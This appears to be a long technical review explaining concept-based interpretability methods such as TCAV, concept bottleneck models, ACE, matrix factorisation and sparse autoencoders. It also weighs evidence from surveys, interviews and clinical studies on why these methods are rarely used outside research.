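# Why concept-based interpretability is little used in practice, and the difficulty of producing and presenting concepts for non-experts

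## What concept-based explanations are and what a user needs from them

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of explainable AI, the field that studies how to show people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. A concept is a property or idea that a person could recognise, such as "striped" in a photograph or "urgent tone" in an email. A concept-based explanation describes a model, or a single prediction, in terms of concepts and how much each one mattered. Older explanation methods mostly score parts of the raw input, such as individual pixels or columns of data. Researchers have published a growing number of concept-based methods since about 2018, but they are still the main users of these methods.

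### A bird app and two ways to explain it

Merlin is a phone app that names the bird in a user's photo or sound recording but does not explain its answer. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 Merlin users and showed them mock-ups of explanations the app might offer. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so the mock-ups did not show how the app actually works. One was a heat map that marked in red the regions of the photo that counted as evidence for the species. Another listed traits in words, such as "long beak", "black feathers" and "white body", each with a number showing how strongly it counted for or against the identification.

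The heat map is a form of feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its effect on the prediction. Many participants found it too coarse because it just highlighted the bird. A red patch over a bird's head could mean that the model used the beak's length, the beak's colour or a stripe above the eye, and the viewer has to guess which. A list of traits leaves less to guess, and a user can check it against the photo. One participant said they would not believe an identification that cited red feathers on a bird that had none.

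One experiment gives some support to the complaint about heat maps. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained image classifiers on pictures with captions written into them, then removed the captions to find out whether each classifier relied on the object or the text. Fifty online workers looked at heat maps for these classifiers and judged which of the two had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The test covered only three kinds of object and two kinds of heat map, and the workers saw no concept-based explanations for comparison. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, still make much the same complaint to justify a new method, which names a trait such as "yellow beak" and marks where it appears in the image.

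The definition of a concept is less settled than the example suggests. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, quotes a definition that includes "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea". Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position*, a critique of explainability research, that the term remains underspecified. Because the term is so loose, a researcher can call a cluster of image patches a concept before anyone has checked that people recognise the same thing in it.

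### Explaining a finished model

Some methods examine the inside of an existing model. For any input, each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers called activations. If a layer has 500 units, its activations represent each input as a point in a 500-dimensional space. Many recognisable properties seem to correspond roughly to directions in that space. A concept direction is one that stands for a single concept, and researchers take an input that lies further along it to have more of that concept.

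The 2017 paper on heat maps and captions, formally published in 2018, turned this idea into a test called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. She collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. She then fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept direction, *v*, is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the striped side. The method doesn't need many examples; Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from a search engine for one of the concepts they tested.

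She then takes all the zebra photos and works out, for each one, whether the network's zebra score would rise if the activations moved a tiny step along *v*. Write *a(x)* for the activations of photo *x* and *h* for the function that turns activations into the zebra score. The sensitivity of that photo to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

and the TCAV score is the share of the class for which the sensitivity is positive:

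TCAV = (number of zebra photos with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photos)

A score of 0.9 means that a nudge towards "striped" raises the zebra score for nine zebra photos in ten. The count ignores the size of the increase, so a large effect and a barely measurable one can give the same score. Even random photos yield a direction. To guard against this, the paper repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random photos, and keeps a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

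### Building concepts into the model

The other family of methods makes the model work through concepts from the start. People had tried this in the 2000s and mostly given it up when ordinary neural networks became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts and then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone:

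y = f(g(x))

Here *x* is the input, *g* turns it into concept values, and *f* turns the concept values into the answer *y*. In the bird version, *g* maps a photo to 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and *f* picks one of 200 species. Since *f* receives only the attributes, a user who reads them sees all the information available to *f*.

The user can also intervene by changing a concept's value, and the model then recomputes its prediction. Koh and colleagues tested this with a model that predicted ten clinical signs from knee X-rays and then graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Replacing just two of the predicted signs with their true values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from stored labels and no radiologist took part, so Koh and colleagues were in effect assuming a user who knows which signs to check and reads them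 as the original graders did.

Both families have drawbacks. A bottleneck requires training a new model, which is sometimes slightly less accurate. The best bird version misnamed 19.9% of test photos, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, although the bottleneck did slightly better on the X-rays. TCAV doesn't change the model, but the model may not represent the concept. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the bird attributes from an ordinary network's activations, about 9% were wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck. Research on bottlenecks has still grown quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 papers, including two from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

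### Who chooses the concepts

TCAV and the 2020 concept bottleneck model both rely on predefined concepts, which people choose and label before they run the method. These labels are costly and often poor. The bird dataset has nearly 12,000 photos, and its attribute labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority label for each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label.

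A deeper difficulty is that people may not guess which concepts a model uses. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, used an algorithm to find concepts in a widely used image classifier. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training photos they checked. An analyst who tested only "ball", "hoop" and "court" with TCAV would have had three sensible scores but missed the jerseys.

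An automatically extracted concept is one that an algorithm finds in a model's internal activity, without a person defining or labelling it first. The algorithm needs a probe dataset, the collection of inputs that researchers run through the model to find or label its concepts. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned list, where each item is a candidate concept. Builders of bottlenecks have also moved away from hand labels. Knab and colleagues describe how some now discover concepts in the data, while others use models that link images and text to supply the labels.

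Extracting concepts mostly postpones the human work. A predefined concept such as "striped" has a name before anyone finds its direction, but an extracted concept starts as an unnamed direction or group of similar image patches. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that extracted concepts may be uninterpretable, and that somebody still has to label them by hand.

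### Who the explanation is for

Developers build and repair models. Non-experts have no training in machine learning. They include domain experts, such as radiologists, who are trained in the task, and lay users, who have no professional training in it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) makes similar distinctions and adds auditors, who know a moderate amount about both the task and the technology.

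These people want different things from the same system. According to *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, a developer may look into the data or the model's structure, a domain expert may check a prediction against what the field knows, and a person affected by a result may want the reason for it or a way to get a different one. The developer can act on the finding about basketball jerseys by collecting photos of basketballs without players and retraining the model.

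A domain expert may learn from an explanation that a model is making a mistake and still be unable to correct it. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade, and the model often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but TCAV gave her no way to do so. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe this as a general problem, because a developer can change parameters or training data, while a domain expert may want to impose a rule but lack the authority to retrain the model.

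Lay users include patients and loan applicants, who may want to contest a decision, but also people who use an app such as Merlin to identify birds. The 20 participants in the Merlin interviews ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and five used, studied or worked with AI day to day, so not all were lay users. Fourteen hoped to learn from the explanations how to identify birds by themselves. Seven would use them to decide when to trust the app, and four to take better photos for it. Only three, all with a strong AI background, thought of sending corrections to the developers. Understanding the model for its own sake had limited appeal, and one beginner preferred not to know how it worked because that would "ruin the mystique".

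Those uses mostly concern the photo in hand. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) makes the same distinction between non-experts, who may care about one or a few predictions, and machine-learning experts, who may care about the model's general behaviour. A TCAV score describes a whole class, so a developer can use it to learn that stripes matter for zebras, but it doesn't explain to a zoo visitor why the app called this animal a zebra. A bottleneck's concept values, however, describe a single photo. Sparse autoencoders are mainly for developers, the only group Dhar and colleagues list as well suited to them.

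### What has to go right

Between a model's activations and a non-expert's better decision lie six steps, and a concept can fail at any of them.

1. Someone has to extract it. An algorithm searches the activations for candidates, or people define the concept in advance and test for it.

2. It has to be good enough, in three respects. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Coherence is how clearly the examples of a concept look to people like examples of one thing. Completeness is how much of the model's accuracy can be recovered from a given set of concepts alone. On the scale that Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe, 1 means all of it and 0 means no better than guessing. They want such a measure because a TCAV score shows only that a concept is related to a prediction,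 and the concept that matters most may be one nobody has found.

3. It needs a concept name, the word or phrase that a person or a model attaches to it. The name has to fit the concept and also the reader. Several of the more experienced birders in the Merlin study found "white body" too general and wanted the terms birders use, such as "rump" and "wingbars".

4. An interface has to show it, in words, example images or marked regions, and in a number that a person can take in.

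5. The user has to understand it. "Like is 1.7 good?" asked one Merlin participant about the weights beside the concepts, and this was somebody with a strong AI background.

6. It has to improve a decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat faithfulness as necessary in most cases but rarely enough by itself, and one of their examples of an explanation that falls short is a heat map on a mammogram. The map may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found, and still give her no help with the diagnosis or with what to do next.

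## How often concept-based methods are used outside research

Nobody appears to have published a census of how organisations use concept-based explanations. The evidence consists of partial counts from conference papers, a survey, interviews, clinical studies and the documentation of cloud services. Most of these suggest that practitioners mainly use feature attribution, even though concepts are a leading topic in research on explanation. But the samples are small, and several counts measure something other than use.

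### What would count as use

A company could show concepts to the people who rely on its model, for example by telling a radiologist which signs led the software to a diagnosis. Its developers could also use concepts to find out why a model fails, without customers knowing. Or a software firm could add a concept method to a standard tool, making it available to thousands of customers even if none of them ran it.

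Evidence for one of these is poor evidence for the others. For example, cloud customers may ignore a feature, while a bank's engineers may rely every day on a script that nobody outside the bank has seen. A published application is even weaker evidence. Poeta and colleagues found more applications of concept methods in medicine than in any other field, but several of these are general methods whose inventors tried them on medical data. Other researchers applied TCAV to a skin-cancer classifier and found that its concepts were close to the ones dermatologists use. This result describes the classifier and could have been obtained without any dermatologist working with it.

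### Common in papers, less common among users

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer the most direct comparison between research and use. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. They also surveyed 34 people who had worked with methods for explaining finished models.

| Type of explanation | Share of 617 papers | Share of 34 respondents |
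|---|---|---|
| Concept-based, including sparse autoencoders | 31% | 29.4% |
| Feature attribution | 18% | 70.6% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (analysis of a network's internal computations) | 19% | 11.8% |
| Data attribution (tracing a prediction to training examples) | 2% | 8.8% |

Concepts were the most common topic in the papers, well ahead of attribution, but 24 respondents had worked with attribution and 10 with concepts. A paper could fall under more than one topic, and respondents could choose more than one.

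The paper counts are approximate. When the researchers answered 25 of the questions themselves, they agreed with the language model 88% of the time. They also ran the same questions on papers from two more conferences, both held in 2025. They found that 42% of the papers at the computer-vision conference and 25% at the language-processing conference were about concepts, so the interest in concepts isn't limited to the first three conferences.

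The survey is harder to interpret, partly because 70.6% of respondents worked in academia and only 17.6%, or six people, worked in industry. The question asked which methods they had used or studied in a recent project, so a doctoral student writing a paper about sparse autoencoders counts the same as an engineer who relies on them at work. The published results don't break the methods down by employer, and the ten people who chose concepts could include all six from industry or none of them. The 29.4% figure therefore can't be used to measure industrial use or to show that it is negligible. Even in a random sample of 34, ten positive answers would be consistent with a true share of about 17% to 46%. This sample was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

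In the survey, 52.9% of respondents chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular. Fewer cited rigorous research behind the method (29.4%) or an interface that end users would find friendly (23.5%). Choosing a method for its ease of implementation, documentation or popularity favours those already in wide use.

Half of the respondents intended their explanations for domain experts outside machine learning, and 29.4% for people with no expertise. Yet 44.1% reported difficulty understanding the results or explaining them to end users, and 38.2% had trouble fitting the method into an existing workflow. The published figures combine all methods, so it is unclear whether the ten people who worked with concepts had less of this trouble. That comparison would be useful because easier communication is the main argument for concepts.

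### What practitioners report

Interviews give more direct evidence of everyday practice. The earliest substantial set predates the 2020 paper that revived concept bottleneck models. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described what their organisations had done.

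Feature attribution was by far the most common technique. Bhatt and colleagues list eight example deployments, six of which used it. In five of the eight, the explanations went to machine-learning engineers. In the rest, they went to loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. One organisation explained credit models to lenders and hoped to eventually show its explanations to borrowers too. No interviewee reported deploying a technique that explains a model as a whole, though some had studied such techniques in research. Bhatt and colleagues include methods for describing the concepts a model has learned in this category.

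Interviews from a few years later had similar results. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists who worked on explaining models that process text, ten from companies and five from universities, between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight named SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input. Seven named LIME, which alters an input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Six used gradient-based methods, which calculate how sensitive the output is to each word. A few mentioned attention scores, explainable word embeddings or decision trees. Nobody named TCAV, concept bottleneck models or sparse autoencoders.

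The 15 people sampled had at least two years' experience in the field, so the absence of concept users means more than it would among ordinary programmers. But the sample is small, and even if one specialist in ten used concepts, about a fifth of random groups of 15 would include no concept users.

Although SHAP and LIME were widely used, 11 of the 15 interviewees said that their methods fell short of what they needed. Those in industry complained of slow calculations, high memory use and unmaintained libraries. They also found that an explanation that made sense to them could confuse a client or project partner, and that their usual methods were impractical for very large language models.

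Habit may keep people using familiar methods anyway. In *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), participants had to explain a model that detects diabetic eye disease while following policy requirements, including one for plain-language documentation. For single predictions, 85% used LIME or Anchor, two tools that highlight influential regions of the image, and 19% used libraries such as SHAP, which can also score variables such as age. Participants may have relied on tools they already knew, according to the paper. Kim and colleagues had applied TCAV, a concept-based method, to the same disease years earlier, so a published example was available.

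*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), an experiment on how developers design explanations for end users, suggests in its introduction that many developers have used LIME or SHAP for debugging, but few have probably encountered methods for designing an explanation around its reader. Courses cover those methods less often, and developers can't install them as a library. The experiment didn't test these judgements, but they fit the survey respondents' preference for methods that are easy to implement.

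### What the standard tools offer

Amazon Web Services (AWS) includes an attribution tool, SageMaker Clarify. According to AWS's *Model Explainability* page, Clarify computes SHAP scores for tables, images and text, and charts how a prediction changes as one input changes. The page describes no concept-based method, and Clarify is unlikely to gain one because AWS has closed it to new customers and plans no new features.

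Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes feature attributions and example-based explanations. Example-based explanations find items similar to the input by comparing activations, often from the layer just before the output. Google advises trying a few layers and choosing one by a measure such as how often the examples share a class, or by whether the examples look sensible. Many concept methods start in a similar way, by looking for inputs with similar activations, but they must then establish what those inputs have in common, which example-based explanations leave to the viewer.

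Microsoft lists several components for its Responsible AI dashboard on Azure, including interpretability, error analysis, counterfactuals and causal inference, but none for concepts. To explain a model, the dashboard trains a simpler model to imitate it and applies SHAP to the imitation. This requires only the original model's inputs and outputs, so it works on almost any model a customer brings. The concept-based method TCAV requires the model's activations and example images for every concept, which makes it harder to sell as a general service.

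The evidence from open-source software is more mixed. Poeta and colleagues found public code for all but four of the concept methods they reviewed. But code released with a paper is rarely maintained as a product, and Dhaini's interviewees had trouble with poorly maintained libraries even though they worked mainly with the best-known methods. In Moshkovitz's survey, 11.8% of respondents said they could not find an easy off-the-shelf implementation of what they wanted.

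Download figures would give a rough idea of a package's popularity, but they could not establish how often people use concept-based methods outside research. A download may come from a student, a company or an automated test that reinstalls the package every night. Someone who installs a toolkit of ten methods may run only one of them. Even someone who runs a concept-based method may be a researcher comparing algorithms who doesn't intend to show the result to anyone else.

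### How many explanations are tested on people

A company would ideally test concepts on people before offering them to customers, so the number of such tests gives some idea of how many customer uses are on the way. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of a large database that returned 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the previous decade. Of these, 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, included some kind of human study.

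That figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" followed by a word such as "evaluation", "test" or "interview", but not "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". It would also miss an abstract that used none of these phrases and simply reported that twelve radiologists had compared two displays. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to just 7%. But Moshkovitz and colleagues found claims of a user study in about 11% of their conference papers, and Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers in which one in five had involved users. Leading conferences may differ from the rest of the literature, but a tenfold error is quite possible.

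By all these estimates, a large majority of papers include no human test, and some of the tests are weak. Of the 128 human studies, 13 did not report how many people took part. Others asked participants little more than whether they considered the output explainable. The counts also combine every type of explanation, so they can't show whether researchers test concepts less often than heat maps.

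That comparison is possible in medical imaging, at least for studies with clinicians. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians had assessed explanations. Attribution appeared in 37 of them, example-based explanations in 11 and concepts in six. Grad-CAM alone, a popular way of making heat maps, appeared in 20 studies. Among concept-based methods, TCAV appeared in three and concept bottleneck models in two.

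The count of six depends slightly on definitions. Poeta and colleagues treat a prototype, such as a typical image patch that a model compares with new images, as a kind of concept. Ud Din and colleagues classify the best-known prototype method as example-based. Counting it as concept-based would add at most two studies, and attribution would still be far more common.

Most of the 51 studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians and a range of one to 118. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 moderate and eight low, although these figures add up to 52. The high ratings partly reflect sample size, because the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. They did this to avoid treating the views of a few individuals as a consensus, but a careful study of eight specialists would get the same rating as a careless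 one.

In 21 of the studies, specialists inspected the explanations or filled in a questionnaire, and nobody measured whether their decisions changed. Only four studies tested explanations prospectively in a clinical setting. One of the four used concepts, in an obstetric ultrasound system at six hospitals, and was among the eight studies with a low risk of bias. Concepts were therefore more common in these four studies than in the studies overall, but with so few, the difference could easily be due to chance.

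Another 90 papers were excluded at the final stage of screening because no health professional had evaluated their explanations. Together with the 51, they suggest that much research on explaining medical images, whichever type of explanation it uses, never involves the clinicians it is supposed to help.

### Whether the problem is peculiar to concepts

Moshkovitz and colleagues say that explanations of all kinds, not just concept-based ones, rarely influence real workflows, and that people often generate them and then discard them. Their survey only partly fits this claim. Of the 34 respondents, 44.1% said that explanation methods had helped them significantly and 32.4% moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that the help came from informal use, and that earlier research found practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. This is a fair warning about self-reported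 benefits, but it doesn't show that the respondents were not using the methods.

Evidence from industry suggests that explanation in general has become more common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published by August 2025. In studies published before 2022, teams usually improvised their explanations without guidance from their organisation. Studies since 2023 describe formal requirements, internal audits and, in health care and finance, staff whose job includes designing explanations with domain experts. Most of this evidence comes from interviews in which people describe their own work, and only nine of the 161 studies had participants from Asia.

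The reasons for using explanations may also be changing. Earlier surveys found that developers used them mainly to diagnose their own models, but practitioners in *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) wanted them both for debugging and for increasing end users' trust. For example, an explanation might help someone trace the error behind a bad search result, or give a customer a short reason for a recommendation.

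Among developers, attribution is well established and concept-based methods seem to be much rarer, so the low use is specific to concepts. The same is true of the cloud services. The comparison is less clear for end users, because Bhatt and colleagues found that even attribution seldom reached them, and the later studies don't count how often each type reaches them now.

TCAV's age explains little of the gap in use, since its first version appeared in 2017, the same year as SHAP and one year after LIME. But researchers only began to publish prominent results on using sparse autoencoders to explain language models in 2023, and Dhaini and colleagues finished their interviews in September 2024. Similar interviews today might find some people using sparse autoencoders.

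Poeta and colleagues conclude that adoption of concept methods remains limited. They attribute this to the work of labelling concepts, doubts about faithfulness and the difficulty of integrating the methods into existing systems. Their review covers papers published up to July 2023. Their conclusion is an informed reading of the research, but they did not ask organisations whether they had considered concept methods and decided against them.

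### What missing evidence can show

A lack of reported use is stronger evidence that a method isn't used when use would normally be reported. Cloud companies benefit from advertising what their tools can do, so if their documentation doesn't mention concepts, they probably don't offer them. Specialists who use concepts are also reasonably likely to mention them when interviewers ask which methods they use. But a company's use of concepts in a private debugging tool may never be reported. The evidence therefore supports the claim that concepts are uncommon in practice compared with attribution, but it isn't enough to estimate a percentage or to conclude that companies hardly ever use them.

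Some companies may also use concept-based methods without calling them that. One company in Bhatt's interviews analysed video of drivers' faces, and its engineers had found that models could rely on the wrong part of the face. A model trained to detect raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. To detect drowsiness, the company therefore trained a separate network for each sign that experts considered important, such as closed eyes or yawning. It then fitted a simple model to those signs so that engineers could see which signs determined a prediction.

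This has the same structure as a concept bottleneck model, but Bhatt and colleagues describe it in their section on feature importance, as a way to deal with misleading correlations. If a survey had asked the engineers whether they used concept-based explanations, they might well have answered "no".

The same company had trouble summarising what its models relied on across 100 million video frames. Averaging the heat maps was useless because the same pixel can show different parts of the face in different frames. The engineers considered having an algorithm group similar heat maps, which is close to extracting concepts automatically, but people would still have to label each group by hand with what the model relied on.

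## How concepts are extracted automatically

ACE, an early extraction method, groups similar pieces of images, much like the engineers' idea of grouping similar heat maps. Later methods replace the grouping with matrix factorisation or a sparse autoencoder. Others use a language model to list concepts that are likely to matter, instead of searching for them. With all of these methods, people must still choose settings, such as the number of concepts, before the algorithm runs and sort through its output afterwards.

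### Clustering pieces of images

In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues used ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations) to discover that basketball jerseys were important to an image classifier. ACE explains one class of a classifier at a time. It takes the trained classifier and some images of the class, 50 in their experiments, and produces groups of similar image pieces, each with an importance score.

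1. ACE cuts every image into segments three times over, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The coarse cuts tend to capture objects and the fine ones textures. Fifty images give 7,250 segments.

2. It resizes each segment to fit the classifier, fills the space around it with grey and records the activations at one layer. It then sorts the segments into 25 clusters, so that those with similar activations end up together, and keeps only the 40 closest to each cluster's centre. It also drops clusters that are very small or come from just a few images, such as patches of grass from a single photo of a police van.

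3. It gives each remaining cluster a TCAV score. The segments in the cluster take the place of the striped photos that an analyst would otherwise have to collect.

Nobody has to label anything in these steps, but people chose the settings. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and settled on a late one as a compromise, because earlier layers are better at matching textures and colours and later ones at matching objects. They also tried a clustering algorithm that picks its own number of clusters, but it usually produced 30 to 70 that then needed merging, and they got better results by fixing the number at 25. They used the same settings for all 100 classes but suggested tuning them for each class, since a nature scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street. A company with X-rays or photos of machine parts would have even less reason to assume that 25 is right.

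ACE needs little computation, partly because it uses a fast segmentation algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels without recognising objects. Sorting the resulting concepts by hand takes longer. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the classifier treated them differently or whether they should be merged into one concept, "ocean". Someone has to make such decisions for up to 25 clusters per class, and the classifier in the study has 1,000 classes.

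### Splitting activations into parts

ACE puts each segment in exactly one cluster, so a segment showing a zebra's flank against grass has to count as either stripes or grass. Matrix factorisation allows it to be partly both.

The method starts with a table of activations, *A*, which has a row for each piece of an image and a column for each unit in the layer. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) describes one way to fill it. A layer of an image network typically produces a grid of locations, each with its own list of numbers. If the grid is 7 by 7, the image supplies 49 rows, and the rows from all the images go into one long table. The algorithm then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to the original:

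A ≈ UW

Each row of *W* is a concept, expressed as a pattern of activations. Each row of *U* gives the amount of every concept in one piece of an image. In the most common version, non-negative matrix factorisation, neither table may contain negative numbers, so a piece cannot have a negative amount of a concept such as stripes. The user sets the number of concepts, and the algorithm adjusts *U* and *W* to minimise the sum of the squared differences between *A* and *UW*.

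Suppose a layer has only three units and the table contains three pieces:

| Piece of image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra's flank | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Lawn | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Flank against grass | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If the number of concepts is set to two, the algorithm could return (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) as the rows of *W*. The flank then has 3 of the first concept and none of the second, since 3 × (2, 0, 1) = (6, 0, 3). The lawn has none of the first and 2 of the second. The mixed piece has 1 of each, because (2, 0, 1) + (0, 3, 1) = (2, 3, 2). With real activations, some error always remains.

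A person can name the first concept "stripes" only after looking at the pieces that have the most of it. The amounts have no natural unit. Doubling the first row of *W* and halving the first column of *U* leaves the product unchanged, so "3 of the first concept" is meaningful only when compared with the amounts in other pieces.

The approach is closely related to ACE. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, explains that ACE's clustering algorithm can be seen as a special case of factorisation in which each row of *U* contains a single 1, for the segment's cluster, and zeros everywhere else.

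In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) turned factorisation into a full explanation method. (They write *W* with the concepts as columns instead of rows.) They start with all the images the model assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because they want to explain the model rather than the labels. They take crops of these images, which avoids ACE's grey padding, and average each crop's activations to give one row of *A*. They score a concept by measuring how strongly the model's output depends on the amount of that concept. For the class "chain saw", the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

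CRAFT also reduces the dependence on a single layer. If a concept seems to mix several things, the user can take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorise their activations again at an earlier layer. This may split the concept into clearer parts, but a person still has to notice the problem first. Once *W* is fixed, the method can also calculate how much of each concept a new image contains without repeating the search, so it can explain a single photo.

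A factorisation can reproduce the activations well and still lose details that the classifier needs. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, therefore have the algorithm minimise a sum of two terms:

½‖A − UW‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UW))

The first term is the error in the activations. In the second, *h* is the final part of the network, which turns activations into class scores, and KL measures how much the predictions change when *UW* replaces *A*. λ sets how much that change counts, and it has no universal value. Bhusal and colleagues used 0.00001 for two collections of everyday photos and 100,000 for a collection of celebrity portraits.

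They used 25 concepts per class, as Fel and colleagues had done. When they varied the number from 5 to 50 on the everyday photos, faithfulness scores rose sharply up to 25 and then levelled off. This is a reason to extract 25 concepts, but not to show a user that many. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the concepts on people.

Factorising one class with 1,500 images took about 31 seconds on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. At that speed, a classifier with 1,000 classes would take about nine hours, so computation is hardly an obstacle. But people would then have to look through 25,000 concepts.

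### Cutting images where people would

A square crop of a zebra usually includes some background, so someone looking at a row of such crops may not know what they are supposed to have in common. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HU-MCD, which builds on an earlier method, MCD. MCD works directly on the grid of locations inside the network, so it produces blocky regions that may not match the edges of anything in the picture.

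HU-MCD instead uses Segment Anything, a large model trained on outlines that people approved or drew, to divide each image into objects and their parts. It keeps the finest division available but ignores regions that cover less than 1% of the image. A person can recognise the resulting pieces, such as a wheel or an ear, without guessing where the important part begins.

The classifier still needs a rectangular image, and filling the area around a region with grey can distort its activations. HU-MCD therefore passes the region's outline through the network together with the image, and at each layer discards activations that depend only on pixels outside the outline. It also trims the edge of any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, because an exact cutout of the sky around an aeroplane, for example, would reveal the aeroplane's shape.

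HU-MCD then clusters the segments, as ACE does, but represents each cluster by several directions in the activation space, whereas most other methods use one. This allows some variety within a concept. Another set of directions covers what the concepts leave out, and the contributions of the concepts and this remainder add up exactly to the class score. HU-MCD sets the number of clusters from the average number of segments per image, so the user doesn't have to pick a number such as 10 or 25 in advance.

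In Grobrügge's own user study, people recognised more of these concepts than of those from ACE or MCD. One concept for a frog species was a human hand, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photos.

The method has its own drawbacks. The researchers ran the largest version of Segment Anything on 400 images per class, eight times as many as ACE used. The importance scores work only at layers from which the rest of the calculation is linear, usually those near the end of the network. Segmentation and clustering errors still produce some muddled concepts that a person has to remove. The approach also assumes that the classifier relies on regions a person would outline. If it relies on the contrast between an animal and its background, for example, cutting along the animal's edge may destroy the contrast the analyst wants to find.

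### Sparse autoencoders

The methods above usually produce a few dozen concepts for one class, while a sparse autoencoder produces thousands for an entire layer, covering inputs on any subject. Most recent work applies sparse autoencoders to language models, where each input to the autoencoder is the list of activations for one token (a word or part of a word).

Let *x* be that list. The autoencoder first encodes it:

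f = σ(Ex + b)

The table *E* and the numbers *b* give *x* a score for every entry in the learned list, and σ sets most of the scores to zero. In the version used by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a score passes through unchanged if it is above a threshold learned for that entry and otherwise becomes zero. Other versions keep a fixed number of the highest scores. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the scores that are left:

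x̂ = Df + c

Each column of *D* is a concept direction, *f* says how much of each to add, and *c* is a constant. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where the first term is the reconstruction error and ‖f‖₀ is the number of scores that are not zero. Every active entry therefore carries a price, λ. Without it, the autoencoder could spread each input across thousands of entries and nobody could tell what any of them stood for. McDougall and colleagues in practice use a variant that penalises departures from a target number of active entries, which makes the result easier to control.

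This is similar to factorisation: *f* corresponds to a row of *U*, and the columns of *D* correspond to the rows of *W*. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat both as ways of learning a dictionary of directions. The two methods differ in scale, as their autoencoder shows. They trained it on 1.4 million photos to explain an image model whose activations have 768 numbers for each patch. It learned 32,000 concepts, of which about eight are active per patch. Each image has 261 patches and other tokens, so a single photo has about 2,000 active concept values. Some of the concepts would have been hard to predict, such as those that mattered for classification but are active everywhere in the image except on the object.

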